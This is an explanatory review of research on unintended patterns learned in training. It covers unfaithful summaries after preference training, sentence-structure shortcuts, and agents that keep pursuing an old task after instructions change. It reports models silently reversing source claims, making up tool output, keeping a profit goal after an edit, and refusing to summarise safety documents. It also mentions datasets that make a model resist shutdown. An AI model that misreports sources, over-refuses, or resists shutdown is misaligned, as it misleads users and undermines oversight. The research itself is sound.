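Tülu 3's developers trained it in three stages and released the model after each one. They first fine-tuned it on examples. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the better of two responses without a separate reward model. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

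Murray and colleagues measured several accidental patterns after each stage, including a tendency to give much shorter answers in Malay than in English. The later stages strengthened some patterns and weakened others in ways the researchers couldn't predict, but didn't remove them. The 8-billion-parameter version followed the patterns most consistently, but the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions had clearly learned them too.

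One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets contains many prompts written in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and about two thirds of the dataset's responses use a Python tool called SymPy. Tülu 3 can't run SymPy, so it sometimes makes up the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary problems without changing their content, the model used SymPy 50% more often and got fewer answers right. Both effects remained after the last stage of training, which used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to mathematics problems.

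The text before the question in the prompt makes more difference. Murray and colleagues repeated their search with the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its chat service, which are long sets of instructions placed before the user's message. Failures became much rarer but didn't stop. Almost any earlier exchange in the conversation made Tülu 3 less likely to deny a true invention, even if that exchange was itself a denial. The fine-tuning examples were short, isolated questions, so a longer prompt probably looks less like them. People who use these models through a chat application may therefore see fewer of these errors than developers who send bare prompts.

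Preference training can also introduce a substitution. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models generally believe in one version and contradicted it in the other. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it added a separate disclaimer. After fine-tuning on examples, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 was faithful 4.2 percentage points less often when it disagreed with the document. After preference training with DPO, the gap was 31.2 points.

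For documents about safety and social bias, the share of summaries that stated the opposite of the source without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The user had asked what the document said, and the model responded with what it took to be true. The model was allowed to add a disclaimer, so concern about spreading falsehoods doesn't justify misstating the source. Later reinforcement learning narrowed the gap from 26.1 to 23.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, but did not narrow it for the larger one.

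When the models summarised directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 32.3 points. On the safety documents, though, it refused to write a summary 46.6% of the time, which a user would at least notice, and reversed the claim without saying so only 1.3% of the time.

Zahraei and colleagues suspect that faithful summaries of harmful claims were marked as the worse response in the preference data. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO still added 11.5 points in a training run without safety data.

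### Sentence structure as a sign of the subject

The order of parts of speech in a sentence can be an accidental signal, just as a word or a layout can. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of signal. Its best-known example takes the question "Where is Paris located?" and replaces every word except "Paris" with an unrelated word of a similar grammatical type. A model given the resulting question, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", still answered "France".

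To study this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things, such as a place and its country or a person and their occupation. Every kind of fact had its own sentence structure. For countries, the sentence said that the place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the country, and the model had to supply the last word. The researchers then tested the models with the structure that belonged to a fact and with structures borrowed from other kinds of fact. These are the shares of expected answers for the 13-billion-parameter model:

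| Wording of the test sentence | Structure that belongs to the fact | Structure borrowed from another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

The fourth row shows that the Paris example is not typical. Across the three sizes, the models gave the expected answer to nonsense sentences with the right structure only 13% to 24% of the time.

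Shaib and colleagues rely more on the antonyms, which did as well as the synonyms even though they should have reversed the meaning. But in the published antonym sentence for countries, a place is perceived "to lack a superficial detachment" with its country. Lacking a detachment is much the same as being connected, so "France" is still a sensible answer.

The borrowed structures have a similar problem. The researchers kept the wording vague to avoid giving away the subject, so the structure was the main clue to which fact the sentence asked for. In one test, they put "Catalonia" into a sentence structure that the model had learned to use for saying what kind of thing something is. The model answered "province", which they marked wrong because they expected "Spain". Given its training, the model had arguably identified the task correctly. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn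 to infer the task from sentence structure, but it doesn't show that a model would follow the structure when the wording clearly states a different task.

They also tested finished models on questions from a later version of the FLAN collection, including one about the mood of tweets. They sorted the question templates into those a model answered correctly and those it didn't, then replaced words in both groups with synonyms. OLMo-2-7B, which was trained on this collection, scored 85% on the first group and 48% on the second. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

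The method itself produces some of that gap, because a model that fails a question for any reason will probably also fail a version with a few words replaced by synonyms. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm what those models had trained on. They also didn't test reasoning models.

Some individual answers are more persuasive than the averages. When the prompt asked which attitude a cheerful tweet about making art and playing The Sims did *not* express, GPT-4o mini answered "positive". It answered the usual question for that kind of sentence and ignored the "not", as Flan-T5 may have done with negated instructions.

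The researchers didn't test a remedy. According to Zewe, in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, they want to study whether more varied sentence structures in the training data would help. T0's gains from varied phrasing suggest that it might.

### Spotting a pattern before training

Developers may not be able to spot these patterns before training just by reading the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to their apparent subject, such as making it resist being shut down. Most of these side effects are more serious than an unwanted short story, but someone checking the data would face the same difficulty.

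Machine-learning researchers correctly predicted the side effects of 64 such datasets in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets.

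## Agents that continue an earlier task after the instruction changes

An agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps instead of giving one answer. At each step, a program sends the model a prompt containing the task, the agent's recent actions and their results, what the agent can currently observe, and usually a list of possible actions. The model picks an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes into the next prompt.

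After a few steps, the task description is a small part of the prompt, and the rest may already suggest what to do. An agent that was trained on heating food and has picked up some bread will probably move towards the microwave next. If the task is to cool the bread, perhaps only the word "cool" suggests a different action. In the hidden-task formula, the agent's history is evidence about its task, as the familiar wording of a riddle is.

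*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents rely on this kind of evidence. The paper first appeared in June 2026 and was later revised with newer models. The tests use three text-based simulations: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping).

### Replacing the task with "xxxx"

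In the most extreme test, the researchers replaced the task description with "xxxx", kept the rest of the prompt and allowed the models to ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still took an ordinary action in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop.

These rates depend heavily on the situations in the test. In some, recent events pointed to a particular next step, for instance when the agent had picked up an object and carried it to a shelf. In others the next step was open. These are the percentages of responses in which models acted, leaving out borderline situations:

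| Model | ALFWorld, clear next step | ALFWorld, open | ScienceWorld, clear next step | ScienceWorld, open | WebShop, clear next step | WebShop, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.7 | 28.9 | 60.2 | 1.8 | 100.0 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.7 | 14.3 | 58.4 | 13.9 | 99.8 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.3 | 58.3 | 95.8 | 87.5 | 98.0 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 92.1 | 96.4 | 87.8 |

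In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek's model mostly did not act when nothing suggested a next step, while Qwen3-8B acted almost regardless. The contrast is much weaker in WebShop, the only environment where Liu and colleagues fixed the two groups before collecting responses. For the other two, they settled the groups afterwards, with human review, so the size of the contrast there is less certain.

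The models also differed in how often they mentioned that the task was missing before acting anyway. When Qwen3-8B acted in ALFWorld with a clear next step, it mentioned this first 90% of the time, compared with 0.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's written analysis may be incomplete, so this doesn't prove that it failed to detect the problem.

Acting on a guess can be sensible. In another experiment, the researchers ran whole episodes with damaged descriptions, such as "kettle shelf" instead of an instruction to put a kettle on the shelf. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol never asked a question and succeeded in 90.0% of episodes with the damaged descriptions, compared with 94.7% with the full ones. It did not need most of the wording, and neither did Kung and Peng's models when the prompt included solved examples.

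Guessing was much less successful in ScienceWorld. One task originally told the agent to use a red box or a green box depending on whether a temperature was above or below 150°C, but the damaged version called both "the box". GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 84.0% with the full descriptions to 52.0% with the damaged ones, although it could have obtained the original task by asking. It never asked in 59 of the 62 episodes that it completed with the full description but failed with the damaged one.

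### Putting a different task in its place

The instruction "xxxx" contains no task, so an agent that acts on it is guessing rather than misreading. In a second experiment, closer to the altered riddles, Liu and colleagues took 458 situations, each with a recorded action that suited the original task, and replaced that task with a complete new one for which the action was wrong. They left the history and observations unchanged and checked that the agent could still complete the new task from that point.

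They ran this test on seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, before and during fine-tuning on successful examples from each environment. The table shows how often some of the models repeated the old action, in per cent:

| Model | ALFWorld, before and after fine-tuning | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4 → 21.1 | 0.5 → 10.2 | 10.0 → 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 → 14.3 | 0.6 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 12.0 |
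| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 → 18.9 | 1.0 → 9.1 | 6.3 → 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 → 42.9 | 0.0 → 16.3 | 0.1 → 19.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0 → 55.0 | 2.2 → 33.1 | 4.9 → 22.9 |

The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, all except Qwen3-4B in WebShop. Some of the rise could come from format, because fine-tuning teaches the format and a response that the scoring program couldn't read counted as not repeating the action. But the rate also rose in the same 20 combinations between the 20th training update, when the models had already had some practice with the format, and the 800th.

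Most responses did not repeat the old action, even after fine-tuning, but they weren't necessarily right. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on all three environments together, it repeated the old action in 7.2% of ALFWorld responses and chose one action known to suit the new task in 13.3%. The rest may include other useful steps, since there is often more than one way to start, as well as other mistakes.

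In an earlier version of the experiment, agents trained on heating food sometimes went to the microwave when the task was to cool it. The same models answered correctly when asked directly whether a microwave is for cooling, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the error.

### Two phones and a safe

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that restated the task before every action, which should help if the agent has simply lost track of the task. The model still repeated old actions more often as training went on, in all three environments.

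In one ALFWorld case, the new task was to put two phones in a safe. The fine-tuned model wrote "put two cellphone in safe" and then moved the first phone to a drawer. It could have finished the task in seven actions: go to the safe, open it, put the first phone inside, go to the shelf, take the second phone, return to the safe, and put it inside. The model identified the task correctly but didn't act on it. It could still have corrected the mistake by fetching the phone from the drawer later.

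### Less attention to the task description

When a language model computes its next token, components called attention heads assign each earlier token a weight that controls how much information the head takes from it. Liu and colleagues fed the same 500 prompts and responses per environment to each model at different stages of fine-tuning, and averaged the attention weight on the task description.

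The weight on the task fell, while the weight on the current observation rose. In the median combination of model and environment, the weight on the task fell in 84% of layers and 77% of individual heads, so the change wasn't confined to a few components.

The researchers suggest that this happens because the task stays the same throughout an episode while the observation changes at every step. They illustrate it with a very simple model that adds a task signal and an observation signal, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. Training changes the two weights in proportion to:

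- task weight: task signal × average error
- observation weight: average of (error × observation signal)

If the errors at two steps are +1 and −1, they average zero and the task weight doesn't change. If the observation signals are also +1 and −1, each error multiplied by its signal is 1, so training changes the observation weight. Once a model's outputs roughly fit the task, training can reduce the remaining errors mainly through the observations. Liu and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim it describes a full language model.

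The measured fall is weaker evidence than it seems, because information can reach an answer indirectly. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the withdrawn statement still influenced the answer, multiplying the odds of the withdrawn day relative to the correct day by about 2 to 10. When the researchers blocked the answer's attention to the withdrawn statement, the influence remained in six models. It disappeared when they blocked attention to the statement from all later positions, so the information had reached the answer through the text in between.

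A task description could influence an action by the same route even if it gets little direct attention. Liu and colleagues also measured attention and repeated actions on separate sets of cases, and they describe the link between the two as an association. An experiment that restored attention to the task without changing anything else would better test whether low attention causes the repetition.

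### A penalty for ignoring the task

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the right action under the original task and never tests whether the model would choose it under another. Liu and colleagues add that test to the training. For each example, they swap in one of the ten most similarly worded tasks and calculate how surprising the old response is under each task. The measure of surprise is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is −log of the probability, averaged over the response's tokens. The added penalty is:

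ratio = NLL under the swapped task ÷ NLL under the original task

penalty = max(0, log(ratio before fine-tuning) − log(current ratio))

Training minimises the model's ordinary loss plus 0.3 times this penalty, which applies only if the model is worse at separating the two tasks than it was before fine-tuning.

In an invented example, "go to the microwave" is a single token. Before fine-tuning, its probability is 50% when the task is to heat bread and 25% when the task is to cool it. The negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) are 0.69 and 1.39, a ratio of 2. Partway through fine-tuning, the probabilities are 90% and 85%. The NLLs are now 0.105 and 0.163, and the ratio has fallen to 1.54. The penalty is log 2 − log 1.54, or about 0.26, which adds 0.08 to the loss.

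The example also shows that a small drop in probability can be enough to remove the penalty. A ratio of 2 means that the second probability is the square of the first, so the penalty vanishes once the probability of going to the microwave to cool bread falls from 85% to 81%. With an initial ratio of 10, it would have to fall to 35%. The penalty therefore mostly preserves whatever sensitivity the model had at the start, and it can't be expected to stop the old action from becoming more likely.

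It still raised the average success rate across the three environments on kinds of task left out of the fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B rose from 42.5% to 47.6%, Qwen3-14B from 47.1% to 52.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B by about 3 points. On Qwen3-14B, a penalty based on the plain difference between the two NLLs did worse than no penalty, with 44.9%.

The researchers adapted the idea to reinforcement learning by pairing some low-scoring responses with a different task and training the model to make them less likely for that task too. In WebShop, Qwen3-4B repeated the old action 10.0% of the time before training, 34.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 28.4% after this method, so the method limited the increase but did not prevent it.

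### An instruction against a growing pattern

Agents usually write their own histories, so researchers can't easily vary the strength of the evidence in them. Camassa and Shiller (2026) wrote the history themselves in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. The user asks for "USA" as the answer to every question, but the assistant's earlier replies all say "EU". The model then has to answer a new question. The researchers tested 13 models with 12 different numbers of these contrary replies, from 1 to 50.

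Five of the main conditions require a fixed phrase. One sets USA against EU, and the other four set "I love being helpful" against "I hate being helpful" and "The earth is round" against "The earth is flat", each pair in both directions. Eight more conditions require a full response, such as translating the question into Russian when the earlier replies are in French, writing JavaScript instead of Python, or using a casual tone instead of a formal one. Below, a model's switching point is the smallest tested number of contrary replies at which it followed the instruction at most half the time.

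| Model | Fixed phrases: followed instruction | Switching point | Full responses: followed instruction | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | None up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
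| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

The hidden-task formula predicts that any model that treats replies as evidence will at some point switch from following the instruction to following the pattern in the replies. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the instruction and each contrary reply halves them, the pattern becomes more likely after ten replies. A user who keeps asking questions without objecting to "EU" may also seem content with it, so following the pattern isn't entirely unreasonable.

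But the strength of the evidence doesn't explain all the results. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87% of the time when instructed to say that it loves being helpful or that the earth is round, and 6% of the time when instructed to say the opposite. The number of contrary replies was the same in both cases, so what the model had to say mattered a great deal.

Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied replies make a model more resistant. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 79% and 94% of the time when it had to write a few sentences on a set topic and could ignore the question, but 17% of the time when it had to read the question and label it with one word. Gemma-3 27B showed the same pattern less strongly, but Llama 3.3 did better with the single word, so the explanation fits two of the three models tested.

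Telling models that someone else had written the earlier replies helped five of the six, with Gemma-3 12B rising from 14% to 54%. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. The researchers attribute this drop to noise in a smaller sample, but with 15 trials at each length, chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

Reasoning helped both models that could be tested with and without it. Hermes-4 70B improved from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases, and GPT-5.2 from 17% to 64%. (The paper's main table gives 10% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.) Two of Hermes-4's remaining errors resemble failures on altered puzzles. In one, its reasoning treated a user's request for Russian as a mistaken request for French. In the other, its reasoning contained the correct conclusion, "the response should be 'USA'", but its answer was "EU".

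A longer pattern also puts more text between the instruction and the answer, which could weaken the instruction by itself. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of the pattern from that of the distance, using agents that manage a share portfolio. The agents had to pursue profit first and then minimise emissions, and most models switched less well after a longer first phase. When the researchers replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the problem went away. When they kept the user's messages and replaced only the agent's replies with random text, the problem grew worse with every added reply. They call this evidence suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant, but it points to the pattern more than the distance.

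### When the instruction really does change

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same trading simulation to test an actual change of instruction. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they edited its original instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and non-thinking Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept seeking profit, but Sonnet usually switched in thinking mode.

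Nobody told the agents that their instructions had been edited, so the conversation looked as if they had been disobeying from the beginning. Some may have inferred from this record that pursuing profit was acceptable. In a related test, the agents were told from the start that their goal would change, and most newer models recognised the new goal when it took effect. But after taking over a long history from a weaker model, many put new money into shares that fit the new goal and failed to sell the old ones.

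Robots can also continue an earlier task after the instruction changes. *DeRail* (2026) gave robot-control models a new instruction partway through a movement, such as turning on the stove instead of picking up a bowl. In one simulated test, the model π0.5 completed the new task 90% of the time if the change came after 10 steps and 34% if it came after 25. By then the gripper is often close to the first object, and in training that view was nearly always followed by a grasp. Even models fine-tuned on the instruction "remain still" often kept reaching.

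To correct this, the researchers calculate the movements for the new instruction and for the tasks that seem to be interfering, then push the robot further away from the interfering tasks' movements. This raised success after 25 steps from 34% to 44% without retraining.

An announced correction works better for web agents, at least with strong models. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) had users correct a mistaken request about 60% of the way through a task. Claude Opus 4.5 then completed the corrected task more than half the time, while agents that never received the correction almost never did. The study didn't compare this with giving the correct request from the start, so the remaining failures may be due to the difficulty of the tasks rather than the earlier request.

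Developers can also remove some of the misleading history. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that agents tend to imitate their own earlier replies. They tried deleting all but the latest exchange whenever the history reached 12 exchanges. Qwen3-8B's average score on eight agent tasks rose from 54.4 with the full history to 68.9, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 64.6 to 71.1. However, the tasks in that study didn't change partway through, and an agent sometimes needs its history to know what it has already done.
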